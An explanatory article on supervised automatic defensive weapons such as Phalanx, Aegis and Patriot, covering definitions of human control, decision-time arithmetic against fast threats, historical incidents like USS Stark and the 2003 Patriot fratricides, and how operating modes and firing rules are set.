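# Supervised defensive weapons: automatic engagement of fast threats while an operator can interrupt

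## What a supervised defensive weapon is and how it works

A supervised defensive weapon selects and engages targets on its own while an operator monitors it and can stop it. Warships carry such weapons against anti-ship missiles. Armies place them around bases to shoot down rockets and mortar shells, and some tanks have small versions that fire at incoming anti-tank rounds. All these threats arrive fast and with little warning. People decide beforehand what the weapon may shoot at, and a computer then picks out the individual targets.

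*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems, traces the idea from the Second World War, when naval gunners tracked aircraft by hand and the gunsight only corrected for how far ahead of the target they had to aim. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles then left gunners less time to do this. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying Soviet missiles in 1967, navies began to want a gun that could react without waiting for a crew. The American Phalanx, still the best-known example, entered service in 1980.

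### Definitions

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive governing these weapons, classifies them by what the operator does. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", even after a malfunction, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

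Under the directive, a particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a model of aircraft does not. An officer who sets a weapon to attack anti-ship missiles has therefore fixed only a target category, meaning a class of objects that the sensors can recognise by measurement. In the directive's sense, the weapon selects the targets within that category, even if the officer is sure what is coming.

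Most writers describe the same differences in terms of a loop. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, put a human "in the loop" where a person has decided on the specific targets, "on the loop" where the machine selects them and a person can monitor and halt it, and "out of the loop" where nobody can. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) matches the directive's categories to these phrases. The phrases are imprecise, however. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that "on the loop" usually means that a human could intervene but does not have to.

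A fighter pilot who launches a homing missile at an aircraft beyond visual range may be unable to call it back, but the missile is still semi-autonomous because the pilot chose that aircraft. The Israeli Harpy is autonomous because it flies a search pattern, looks for radars of a certain kind and dives into one when it finds it. Scharre and Horowitz calculate that a Harpy with a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour can stay up for at least 2.7 hours, and in that time the people who launched it don't know which radar it will hit and can't stop it. Scharre and Horowitz also class the PMK-2, a sea mine that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes, as autonomous, though the US directive doesn't cover mines.

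The boundary with weapons that need permission for every shot causes more disagreement. A supervised defensive weapon fires unless a person vetoes the shot. Bode and Watts put both kinds of weapon "on the loop" if the program has picked the target, whereas the directive would call a weapon that needs permission semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps the decision. Bode and Watts argue that when the system runs at machine speed, approval becomes very like a veto. However, if the operator freezes, looks away or cannot decide, a supervised weapon fires and one that needs permission does not, even though the two may well feel alike at the console.

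Official statements about "lethal autonomous weapons" may not cover supervised weapons, because the term has no internationally agreed definition. The Congressional Research Service uses it for weapons with the human out of the loop and reports that the United States is not known to have any. The directive's class of autonomous weapon systems is broader and includes supervised ones, which the US Navy has had since 1980. The directive also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Service explains that this covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon and does not require manual control of it.

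### From search to assessment

An air defence system has four main parts: radars, a command module (the computers and consoles that process the radar data), launchers or guns, and the interceptors they fire. Strictly, an engagement begins when a weapon is assigned to a target and ends with a hit or miss, but much of what can go wrong happens before the weapon is assigned. The sequence below builds on the three stages in Bode and Watts (assessment, prioritisation, engagement) and follows one missile as it approaches a ship.

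1. **Search.** The radar sweeps the sky with radio pulses and picks up the echoes. The crew has already switched the system on and set its mode and limits, and this is where people have the most time to think.

2. **Detection.** One echo stands out from the clutter that waves, rain and birds produce. Software applies the threshold. An operator may notice something the software has passed over, but ordinarily has little to do here.

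3. **Track.** The computer joins successive echoes that fit a single moving object into a track, its running record of that object's position, speed, course and assumed identity. From then on the operator deals with the track, usually a symbol on a screen, and not with the object. He can compare it with other sensors if the ship has them.

4. **Classification.** The system assigns the track to a type, such as ballistic missile, cruise missile or aircraft, largely from its speed and path. An operator can question the label if he has some other information to set against it.

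5. **Identification.** Someone or something has to settle whether the track is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The system compares the track with its approved engagement zones, which planners draw up from data on civilian flight paths and friendly military aircraft, and on some systems it also uses IFF (explained below). A person can add what the computer lacks, for instance a radio call or a report from another ship.

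6. **Ranking.** With several threats in the air, the command module puts them in order according to parameters that people programmed earlier. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute, singles out threat assessment in defensive systems as a function that generally does need direct human supervision, because it bears on the use of force. The operator can change the order if he is quick.

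7. **Assignment.** The system pairs a weapon with the track and calculates where the interceptor can meet it. The engagement proper begins here, and an operator can still cancel it or choose another weapon.

8. **Firing.** In manual mode the weapon waits for a person to authorise the launch. In automatic mode it fires at whatever qualifies unless the operator stops it.

9. **Assessment.** Sensors show whether the track has broken up or is still coming. If it is still coming, the system can fire again, and the operator can order it to cease.

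IFF (identification friend or foe) is a radio system for identifying friendly aircraft. Equipment on the ship or at the battery sends a coded signal, and a transponder in the aircraft automatically replies with the valid code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The transponder may have failed, the crew may have switched it off or loaded the wrong code, or the aircraft may be a civilian airliner, which does not carry the military codes. A system that treated a missing reply as proof of hostility could fire on a friendly aircraft because of an equipment fault.

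Rules of engagement are the orders by which a command authorises and limits the use of force. They cover more than shooting, including where forces may position themselves and which capabilities they may use. These orders are addressed to people. Programmers and crews can turn some of them into settings, such as a zone where the weapon must not fire, but the operator has to apply the rest. Rules of engagement also change with the situation, and armed forces seldom publish them. Bode and Watts conclude that a system may have an automatic mode that its owners rarely or never allow, and that researchers cannot learn this from its technical description.

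These weapons work only if operators know which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The Department of Defense therefore requires an interface that makes this clear, gives feedback on the system's status, and provides clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

### The main families

The evidence that a given weapon has an automatic mode is often weak. Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of 28 air defence systems from open sources, including manufacturers' press releases and sales material, and they advise readers to treat the entries as indicative. Companies have a reason to emphasise autonomy to customers and downplay it before the United Nations, and nobody publicises failed tests. An automatic mode is better established when armed forces or independent researchers describe it than when it appears only in the seller's literature.

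**Ships' close-in guns.** Phalanx combines its own radar with a 20-millimetre Gatling gun and is a ship's last layer of defence against missiles. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, Kunstmann (2025) describes such weapons as detecting, tracking and engaging targets, with automated responses faster than human reaction. The article is publicity, but it comes from the service that operates the gun and agrees with the independent studies. One British statement seems to contradict it. In November 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". He may have meant that a human must approve each burst, even if the gun can fire without approval. Or he may have meant only that a human must decide to switch the gun to automatic, which would be ordinary supervised operation described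 in more reassuring terms.

**Area air defence.** Aegis, the combat system of American and several allied warships, and Patriot, a land-based missile system, protect a much larger space and defend against aircraft as well as missiles. Scharre and Horowitz list both as human-supervised autonomous systems, and Bode and Watts report that both have an automatic mode, though for Aegis only in certain circumstances. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls Patriot nearly autonomous, with only the launch decision left to a human, which means the system needs permission to fire. But John Hawley, who studied Patriot for the US Army, writes that engagements against ballistic missiles are too complex and too short for direct human participation. The two accounts are compatible if they describe different modes of the same battery. For some other systems, the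 public evidence is thinner and comes from interested parties. The European manufacturer MBDA advertises its SAMP/T as "highly automated", which could apply whether a human or the system decides to launch. People involved in designing India's ballistic missile defence have said that it may need a human only to abort an interception.

**Defence of bases against rockets and mortar shells.** The US Navy's Phalanx gun also has a land version, called Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar. British military doctrine from 2017, quoted by Bode and Watts, describes Phalanx as able to destroy incoming rockets with self-destruct rounds within "very limited parameters", so the automatic mode is officially documented here too. The operator's role in Israel's Iron Dome, which fires missiles at rockets, is less clear. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that people overseeing systems of this sort were limited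 to "accepting or overriding the computer's plan of action" within seconds, which could mean either that the system needs permission to fire or that it fires unless a person vetoes it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, described Iron Dome in 2020 as offering a human override, which suggests a veto.

**Active protection of vehicles.** Sensors on a tank detect an incoming rocket or missile and the system fires at it close to the hull. The Soviet Drozd dates from 1983, Russia's Arena from 1993 and Israel's Trophy from 2007. Scharre and Horowitz describe all such systems as engaging automatically, but they cite mostly manufacturers' pages and the trade press, and Bode and Watts left these systems out of their catalogue. Trophy's automatic function is therefore advertised and widely reported, but how a crew supervises it is poorly documented.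 Scharre and Horowitz concede that engagements are so short that controllers may be unable to prevent a wrong one and may only be able to stop the system from making more.

**Counter-drone guns and lasers.** Many of the guns now used against drones are older air defence weapons, such as the Russian Pantsir-S1. Bode and Watts give a reported response time for its automatic mode, but the figure comes from the kind of open sources they warn about, so the mode is better described as advertised than documented. They also cite media reports from Libya that Pantsirs struggled against small drones and were destroyed. Lasers are at an earlier stage. Kunstmann mentions that the US Navy has adapted Phalanx, an automatic gun, as a platform for laser weapons, but doesn't describe a mode in which the laser fires on its own. Sharing the gun's mount does not show that the laser can also fire automatically.

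### Fixed rules and machine learning

These weapons are less sophisticated than the word "autonomous" suggests. The US directive uses the word to describe the operator's role, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. Scharre and Horowitz describe the supervised systems as engaging threats that meet certain criteria, under rules that people programmed in advance. A simplified rule might be to engage any track that is closing faster than a set speed, inside a set range, and on course to hit the ship. The weapon can choose among several actions depending on its sensor readings, but people wrote the list of actions. Bode and Watts borrow a comparison with the robot vacuum cleaner, which finds its own way around a room but is not very smart.

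Whether air defence has long used artificial intelligence depends on how broadly the term is defined. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that it could be found in American weapons from 15 or 20 years earlier. A recent upgrade of the Dutch Goalkeeper gun reportedly detects targets faster "partly due to new algorithms", but these need not involve machine learning. In their table of how such functions work, Bode and Watts list pre-programmed action under current systems and machine learning under "potential future systems".

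Drones have given developers a stronger reason to use machine learning. A missile can be recognised by its speed, but a small drone can be about as slow as a bird and return a similar radar echo. A rule that uses only speed and size will therefore either let drones through or raise false alarms over birds. Developers instead train software on many radar returns and camera images until it can separate drones from birds, and sometimes one type of drone from another. Machine learning mainly improves detection and classification, steps 2 and 4 in the sequence above. The rule about what to do with an object labelled "drone" can stay as fixed as before, and so can the arrangement for permission or veto.

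Using a trained classifier makes the weapon harder to check. An engineer can tell from a speed threshold which objects will pass it. But a classifier learns the boundary between drone and bird from examples, so engineers have to find that boundary by testing, and some doubt remains about objects unlike any in the training set. Under US policy, the Congressional Research Service notes, a system has to go through testing and evaluation again if machine learning changes its operating state. The Department of Defense also wants proof that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data, which is sensible because an adversary can change the shape of its drones from one month to the next.

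### How many countries have them

People usually quote a February 2015 figure of "at least 30 countries" with supervised defensive weapons. Scharre and Horowitz reached it by listing the operators of selected systems, including Phalanx, Patriot and Trophy. In their introduction, they write that the 30 countries "have" such weapons, but they later describe the same list as countries that "employ or have in development" at least one. South Africa, for example, seems to be included because of a vehicle protection system that was still expected at the time. The figure is therefore a little high as a count of users in 2015, though it must also have missed some because the list covered only selected systems.

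In 2017 SIPRI published a much higher number, 89 states with air defence systems. It counted "semi-automatic" systems along with automatic ones, so its total includes states whose weapons may fire only with permission. The higher number therefore does not mean that the weapons spread to 59 more countries in two years. Another 2017 estimate, by the lawyers James Farrant and Christopher Ford, puts about 2,000 close-in weapons on the ships of more than 45 states. Such guns normally have an automatic mode, so 45 is perhaps the best rough guide to how many states own a supervised defensive weapon, though it leaves out land systems.

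Bode and Watts published a more recent catalogue of 28 systems in 2021 and found that at least sixty states operated one or more of them. The catalogue is a selection, and it includes systems whose automatic mode is only advertised. For the total, they also use SIPRI's figure of 89.

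## How little time a fast threat leaves for a human decision

An operator's decision time runs from when the radar detects a target to the last moment an interceptor can launch in time to stop it. Against a sea-skimming missile, that may be half a minute or no time at all. Most of the case for letting a weapon fire without approval rests on how short this time is.

### The arithmetic

decision time = (detection range − intercept range) / threat speed − system reaction − interceptor flight time

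The time available for an engagement is the time the threat takes to fly from where it is detected to where the defender wants to hit it. The system needs some seconds of that to form a track, classify it and prepare a weapon, and the interceptor needs more to fly to the meeting point. The operator can use what remains to make a decision.

Against a low-flying missile, the curve of the Earth limits the detection range. A radar cannot pick up an object below its horizon, which depends on the height of both the antenna and the target:

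radar horizon in km = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with heights in metres

The square roots come from the geometry of a sphere. The constant would be 3.57 for a straight line of sight, but the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so they reach a little further.

Suppose, in round numbers, that a ship's antenna stands 16 metres above the water and a missile flies at a height of 4 metres, so the horizon is 4.12 × (4 + 2), or 24.7 km. The system takes 10 seconds to react, and the interceptor flies at 800 metres a second.

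| Threat speed | Intercept range | Time until the threat gets there | Reaction plus interceptor flight | Left for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 10 km | 49.0 s | 22.5 s | 26.5 s |
| 300 m/s | 5 km | 65.7 s | 16.3 s | 49.4 s |
| 900 m/s | 10 km | 16.3 s | 22.5 s | none |
| 900 m/s | 5 km | 21.9 s | 16.3 s | 5.6 s |

With the slower missile, which flies a little below the speed of sound, an operator has about 26 seconds to decide on an interception at 10 km, which is short but usable. The faster missile reaches the 10 km mark after 16 seconds, but the system and the interceptor need a total of 22.5 seconds, so even an automatic mode would be more than six seconds too late. At 5 km there are 5.6 seconds to spare, which is very little for a person who has to understand what is on the screen. Automatic engagement helps in cases like this, where there is some time for a decision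 but less than a person needs.

Letting the missile come closer gives the operator more time to decide but leaves less time to respond if the interceptor misses. A 900 m/s missile that gets past an interceptor at 5 km hits the ship less than six seconds later, which leaves almost no time for a second shot.

The low flight path matters at least as much as the speed. If the same fast missile flew at 10,000 metres, it would cross the radar horizon 428 km away, and a radar powerful enough to detect it at that range would give nearly eight minutes' notice.

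All these figures somewhat overstate the time available, because they are calculated as if the radar detected the missile the instant it cleared the horizon and the operator started thinking at once. In practice, the radar takes longer to pick the missile out of the clutter and form a track. Each kilometre the missile travels during a delay reduces the available time by 3.3 seconds for the slower missile and 1.1 seconds for the faster one.

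### Speed and saturation

A rocket fired at a tank from 100 metres away, at 250 metres a second, arrives in 0.4 seconds. Nobody can approve or veto a shot in that time, so the only real human decision about a vehicle's protection system is whether to have it switched on.

At the other extreme, a single drone flying at 50 metres a second and detected at 10 km takes 200 seconds to arrive. An operator can point a camera at it and ask a neighbouring unit whether it has anything in the air, with time to spare. If 40 such drones come at once and one operator takes them in turn, he has 5 seconds for each. Allowing for the interception reduces this to 3.7 seconds, assuming a gun that hits drones at 2 km and the same reaction and flight speeds as before.

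The drones in the second case fly no faster than the one in the first, but there are more of them. An attack with more simultaneous threats than the defender can handle one by one is called a saturation attack. Speed and saturation call for different remedies, though people often describe both as leaving "no time for a human". Extra operators don't help against a single fast missile, because they all face the same deadline. They help a lot against the 40 drones. Ten operators with four drones each would have 50 seconds per drone, if they had enough consoles and could divide the sky without overlap.

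In a saturation attack, an officer who is satisfied that all 40 tracks belong to one hostile raid could also approve them in a single decision instead of drone by drone. Because a human would still be giving permission, the weapon would remain semi-autonomous under the US directive. The danger is that one of the tracks could be a friendly aircraft.

Automation removes only the delay of waiting for a human decision. A battery with twelve interceptors can still stop at most twelve drones if it fires one at each, however quickly it assigns them.

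### The argument from speed

Scharre and Horowitz say that militaries have used supervised weapons where it would be "physically impossible" for people to act before each engagement and still defend effectively. Their claim contains the core of an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Against some attacks, a person who has to approve each shot is too slow.
2. A machine is fast enough to stop those attacks, and accurate enough to be trusted with them.
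3. Holding fire costs more than the rare mistake the machine will make.
4. So the weapon should be free to engage those attacks without approval.

The conclusion applies only to "those attacks." Even if every step of the argument is correct, it does not by itself justify putting the weapon in automatic mode against a single slow drone that will take 200 seconds to arrive.

Some people who are wary of automation also support a narrow version of the conclusion. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO-affiliated air power centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) consider defence against hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. They prefer requiring the operator's permission ("management by consent") to giving the operator a veto ("management by exception"), because having to agree keeps the operator engaged. But they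 depart from this preference when almost no time is available. The essay is informed opinion, since it proposes experiments but reports none.

### Whether the person is too slow

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the US frigate Stark with two Exocet anti-ship missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship did not fire, and its Phalanx gun was not in automatic mode.

The U.S. Navy's (2018) investigation record, released with many passages blacked out, gives a fairly exact timeline. The crew had been receiving reports about the Mirage from a radar aircraft for about an hour when Stark's own radar picked it up at 20:58. At 21:03 a radar operator asked the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the ship's defence while the captain was in his cabin, for permission to radio a warning. The officer told him to wait. At 21:05 the Mirage turned towards the ship, and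 nobody in the control room noticed. The aircraft launched one missile at about 21:07 and another a minute later. Both struck at about 21:09.

So the crew had eleven minutes from their own radar contact, four from the turn and roughly two from the first launch. Each figure could be off by a minute because the investigators had to reconcile several clocks. A few days after the attack, Captain Glenn Brindel said that he had no warning of a missile until a lookout sighted it and that this left only a few seconds, as the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reported. That may well be how it felt on board, but the lookout had reported a bright light on the horizon at about the time of the first launch, and the crew at first took it for something on the surface.

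Three days earlier, another American ship, the destroyer USS Coontz, had faced the same threat. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, when an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, the crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the plane, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. They did in time nearly everything that Stark's crew failed to do, though their situation was easier because the Mirage never turned towards Coontz.

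The officers on Stark therefore failed more in recognizing the threat than in reacting to it. Iraqi aircraft flew over American ships every day, Iraq was close to being an ally, and the officers expected the Mirage to pass by. The ability to fire faster would not have changed that expectation.

Automatic mode might have saved the ship, since the gun's response would not have depended on what the officers expected. An unnamed source quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that the gun would have worked "if they had flipped the switch to automatic". The Navy's investigators took a broadly similar view of the ship's weapons as a whole, and the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes their judgement that the combat system could have defended her "if properly employed".

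However, the switch was only one of several problems. The missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, close to the edge of the arc the gun could cover, and Stark never turned. The U.S. Naval Institute says Phalanx "might have" stopped both missiles if it had been in automatic mode and the ship had turned. The gun had also been failing one of its routine tests on and off because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it since 22 March. I think automatic mode would have given Phalanx at most a fair chance of stopping both missiles.

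An automatic mode protects an inattentive crew only if someone has turned it on beforehand, and the officers on Stark saw no reason to do so. Brindel said that the crew were changing the gun from manual to automatic when the missile hit, but the U.S. Navy investigators found that it stayed in stand-by throughout. Its operator had gone to the toilet at about 20:50 and had not come back.

### Earlier detection and layered defence

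Detecting a threat sooner gives an operator more time to decide. Moving the radar from the earlier example to a helicopter at 400 metres extends the horizon for the same sea-skimming missile from 24.7 km to about 91 km. For an interception at 10 km, an operator facing the 900 m/s missile then has 67 seconds instead of none. The helicopter must stay in the air, and the ship must be able to use its data without much delay.

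The attack on USS Stark shows the limit of early detection. The crew had an hour's notice of an aircraft, but no notice of an attack until the Mirage turned. Detecting an aircraft 100 miles away doesn't reveal what its pilot intends, whereas a missile already flying at the ship is much less ambiguous. Early detection therefore gives operators the most useful time against missiles and rockets, and less against aircraft whose pilots may not yet have done anything hostile.

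Layered defence is the other way to gain time. A warship tries to hit an incoming missile far out with long-range missiles, then closer in with shorter-range ones, and finally with its gun. The crew can deliberate over the early shots and leave only the final one to the automatic system.

On 30 January 2024 the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen, fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced the interception without naming the weapon Gravely used. Officials told CNN, for *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, that the missile had come within a mile of the ship, whereas destroyers had stopped earlier ones at eight miles or more. They also said that Gravely had used its close-in gun, its last layer of defence, for the first time in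 the campaign.

*US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives the speed of such Houthi missiles as around 1,100 km/h, or 306 metres a second. At that speed, a missile is about 42 seconds from the ship at eight miles and a little over five seconds away at one mile. The crew had almost no time left even though this missile was subsonic, the easy kind in the table above.

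Nobody has explained publicly why the missile got so close. In Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), retired Navy captain Jan van Tol suggested several possibilities, including that the missile may have flown so low that the radar picked it up late, or that the crew may have tried other weapons and missed. Layered defenses give a crew more time only while the outer layers work. When those fail, the crew has to rely on the layer that leaves the fewest seconds to decide, and the case for automatic mode is strongest there.

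### Whether the machine is good enough

Gravely's gun was fast enough to hit one missile at the last moment, but this is limited evidence. The published accounts don't establish that the gun was in automatic mode when it fired. Military Times, relying on the US military's press statements, noted that destroyers had mostly shot down one or two targets at a time. Van Tol thought that the Houthi weapons did not seem high-performance, and that it remained to be seen how crews would handle a coordinated salvo.

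For the argument to hold, the machine must also choose the right target, and how well it does so depends heavily on what else is in the sky. Over open water, little other than a threat flies straight at a warship at 300 metres a second. A fixed rule is much harder to apply correctly at a base near a city, where airliners, friendly helicopters and the base's own returning drones fly overhead.

One of Stark's consoles was supposed to sound an alarm when it detected the radar signal of an incoming missile. Its operator had switched off the sound because, he said later, the alarm went off too easily and distracted him. An automatic gun triggered as easily would have fired on those false alarms.

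Cowen and Williams worry about a related weakness they call brittleness. An automated system may compensate for a growing problem without alerting anyone, then fail suddenly when the problem gets too large. They propose a display that warns the operator while the system is still compensating. With 5.6 seconds to spare, the operator could probably do little with the warning.

Drones have revived and strengthened the argument. In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, told a symposium that large swarms were pushing the armed forces towards more autonomy. He wants a system that can "positively ID the threat" and then pick the right interceptor by itself. Identification would therefore come before firing, although Defense One's report of the speech, *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, makes it sound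 as if he wants to shoot before knowing what is there. He called this a place "where we would definitely like to go", which implies that the armed forces have not reached it yet. His reason was saturation, and he thought it more important to bring in more sensors, intelligence and people than to rely on autonomy alone.

The argument from speed assumes that the machine has detected the threat. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone flew undetected into the roof of an American command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait, and killed six soldiers.

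Army investigators found that no radar "or other defensive measures" had detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The soldiers had been in bunkers since seven that morning. The loudspeaker gave the all-clear at about 9:38, and the drone struck about 20 minutes later. The only warning was what soldiers described as a "unique sound" that lasted about ten seconds before the impact, according to ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*.

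The detection range in the formula was zero. An automatic mode could not have saved these soldiers, even if the operator and the system had reacted instantly, because no weapon had a track to engage. A sensor that detected the drone a few kilometres out might have saved them, if a weapon had also been in range.

Accounts differ on whether the port in Kuwait where an Iranian drone killed six soldiers had defences against drones. The Army's report says all American bases in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones. Officers who served at the port told reporters that commanders knew it lacked defences against drones, according to AP's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*. The Army has blacked out much of the report, including more than 50 whole pages, so outsiders can't tell whether the drone flew too low, the sensors were in the wrong place, or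 the size of the Iranian attack played a part.

In an earlier, similar case, a drone killed three American soldiers in January 2024 at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. The Washington Post's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* describes the military's early assessment that the drone had probably flown too low to be detected and that the base had no weapon able to shoot it down. Both drones were slow compared with an anti-ship missile, and if either had been detected at 10 km, a person might have had ample time to decide.

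### The cost of holding fire

The remaining step in the argument compares two errors: failing to shoot at a real threat and shooting at something harmless. Which is worse depends on how likely the track is to be hostile and on how many lives are at stake on each side. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, k the chance that the interceptor works, L the lives lost if a real threat gets through, and M the lives at risk if the track is harmless. Counting lives alone, firing is the better choice when

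p × k × L > (1 − p) × M, that is, when p > M / (k × L + M)

Suppose L is 40, close to the death toll on USS Stark, and k is 0.8. If the defender could mistakenly hit only a friendly fighter with a crew of two, firing makes sense once the probability of a threat exceeds about 6 per cent. If the target could be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the number who died when USS Vincennes shot one down in 1988, the probability has to exceed 90 per cent. For a mortar shell falling on a base, M is close to zero because hardly anything harmless behaves in the same way, so firing makes sense even when the probability of a threat is very low.

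The claim that holding fire does more harm is plainly right for shells, rockets and missiles, which carry nobody, but doubtful for aircraft. Loss of life is not the only harm to consider either. The U.S. Naval Institute points out that American commanders in the Gulf in 1987 were anxious to avoid shooting down an Iraqi aircraft they had wrongly assumed was hostile. That caution may have contributed to the deaths of 37 people on USS Stark, but it wasn't foolish, because Iraqi pilots had flown hundreds of similar missions in the previous nine months without attacking an American warship.

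Whether wrong engagements are rare also depends on how long the crew leaves the weapon in automatic mode. Suppose the weapon would wrongly engage one harmless aircraft in 10,000, and 200 pass through its range each day. If it is left on for a month, 6,000 pass through, and the expected number of wrong engagements is 0.6. If it is switched on only for a ten-minute attack on an ordinary day, one or two pass through, and the chance of a wrong engagement is about 1 in 7,000.

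## What is decided before the attack: operating modes and limits

When an attack leaves only a few seconds to respond, people have to make most of the judgments before any missile is in the air. Without having seen the target, they choose the weapon's operating mode, the part of the sky where it may fire, how long it stays in automatic mode, and the rules for firing.

### Levels of supervision

Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, sorts human control over an attack into five levels. In the version that Bode and Watts use for air defence, they run from most control to least:

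1. A person deliberates about a specific target before starting the attack.
2. The program suggests a list of targets, and a person chooses from it.
3. The program selects the target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. The program selects the target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. The program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

At level 3, the weapon needs the operator's permission to fire, and at level 4, it fires unless the operator vetoes the shot. The levels describe how a crew is using a weapon at a given moment, so the same battery can be at level 3 in the morning and level 4 in the afternoon. The time available for a veto also matters. An operator with 26 seconds to object may have time to check a second sensor first. With 0.4 seconds, as in the example of the rocket fired at a tank, the operator has too little time to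 use a stop button, so the weapon is effectively at level 5.

### The modes of Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx

All three systems let the crew choose between permission and veto, though the controls differ.

| System and mode | What makes a shot happen | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | The operator authorises the engagement | The operator does nothing |
| Patriot, automatic | The operator does nothing | The operator halts the engagement or aborts the missile in flight |
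| Aegis, permission required | The crew enable the launchers with a key, and someone approves the engagement | Either step is missing |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | The launchers are enabled, the track fits a rule, and the operator does nothing | The operator stops the engagement, or the key is off |
| Phalanx, manual | The operator fires after the console shows a recommendation | The operator does nothing |
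| Phalanx, automatic | The operator does nothing | The operator selects hold fire or leaves automatic mode |
| Phalanx, hold fire | Someone must first release the hold | The operator does nothing |

**Patriot.** The main contractor adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s, according to a company engineer who spoke to the psychologist John Hawley (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). Once someone gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle, which was reasonable at the edge of space at the start of a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more crowded and ambiguous airspace, and its automatic mode gives operators few ways to influence an engagement as it unfolds.

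When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews first used it in combat in 1991, because Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for semi-automatic operation. After the war, according to Hawley, the Army trusted the automatic mode far too much. He had warned against this in 1992, so he is not a neutral source, but what happened in 2003 largely supports his account.

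During the invasion of Iraq that year, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado. Commanders then had units put their launchers on standby, while the system stayed in automatic mode, so that any further shot would be reviewed first. In effect, operators again had to permit firing rather than veto it, because nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F-18.

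The tactical director had given permission without realising it. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the batteries' mode or forgot, under pressure, what "ready" would do. The standby arrangement was a sensible precaution, but it meant that a routine order to make the batteries ready also allowed them to fire.

**Aegis.** The settings run from manual operation to Auto-Special, in which the system takes a qualifying track all the way to a launch unless someone intervenes. Which tracks qualify depends on doctrine statements, the if-then rules that the crew enter at a console. A US Navy commander, Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, lists what such a rule can test: range, bearing and altitude; course, speed and how close the track will pass; identity and IFF reply; and whether the object is in the air, on the surface or underwater. An invented example might be:

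*If a track is in the air, within 20 km, below 50 metres, faster than 250 metres a second, on course to pass within 1 km of the ship, and has given no valid friendly reply, then engage it.*

Before a deployment, operators write general rules and rules for particular threats, based on what they know about the weapons in that region. They should update these rules when the ship moves to another region, because a rule that is safe off an empty coast may match harmless traffic off a busy one.

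Several rules can apply at once. Suppose a second rule exempts anything in the corridor that a carrier's jets use to come home. If one of those jets has a dead transponder and flies low and fast towards the ship, just outside the corridor, it meets every condition of the first rule and falls outside the exemption, even though each rule looks sensible on its own. Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators and found that they distrusted the system partly because they did not understand how doctrine statements interact, and partly because the radar can miss real contacts and report false ones.

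The Navy therefore keeps a person in the sequence, according to Montgomery. Crews write the need for permission into the doctrine statements, and a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the missile launchers. She considers these safeguards increasingly dangerous as supersonic missiles spread, and opens with a fictional attack in which such missiles hit a destroyer whose crew had set Aegis to require permission. Calculations of decision time support her view for the fastest missiles. But the story doesn't show how often a peacetime patrol will meet them, and a captain who expects an attack can turn the key beforehand to enable the launchers.

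**Phalanx** is the simplest of the three. *CLOSE-IN WEAPONS SUBSYSTEM*, a US Navy training text, describes an automatic and a manual mode against aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode, the gun's computer determines which track is a threat, fires, and assesses whether the target is destroyed. In manual mode, the computer only makes a recommendation, and the operator has to fire.

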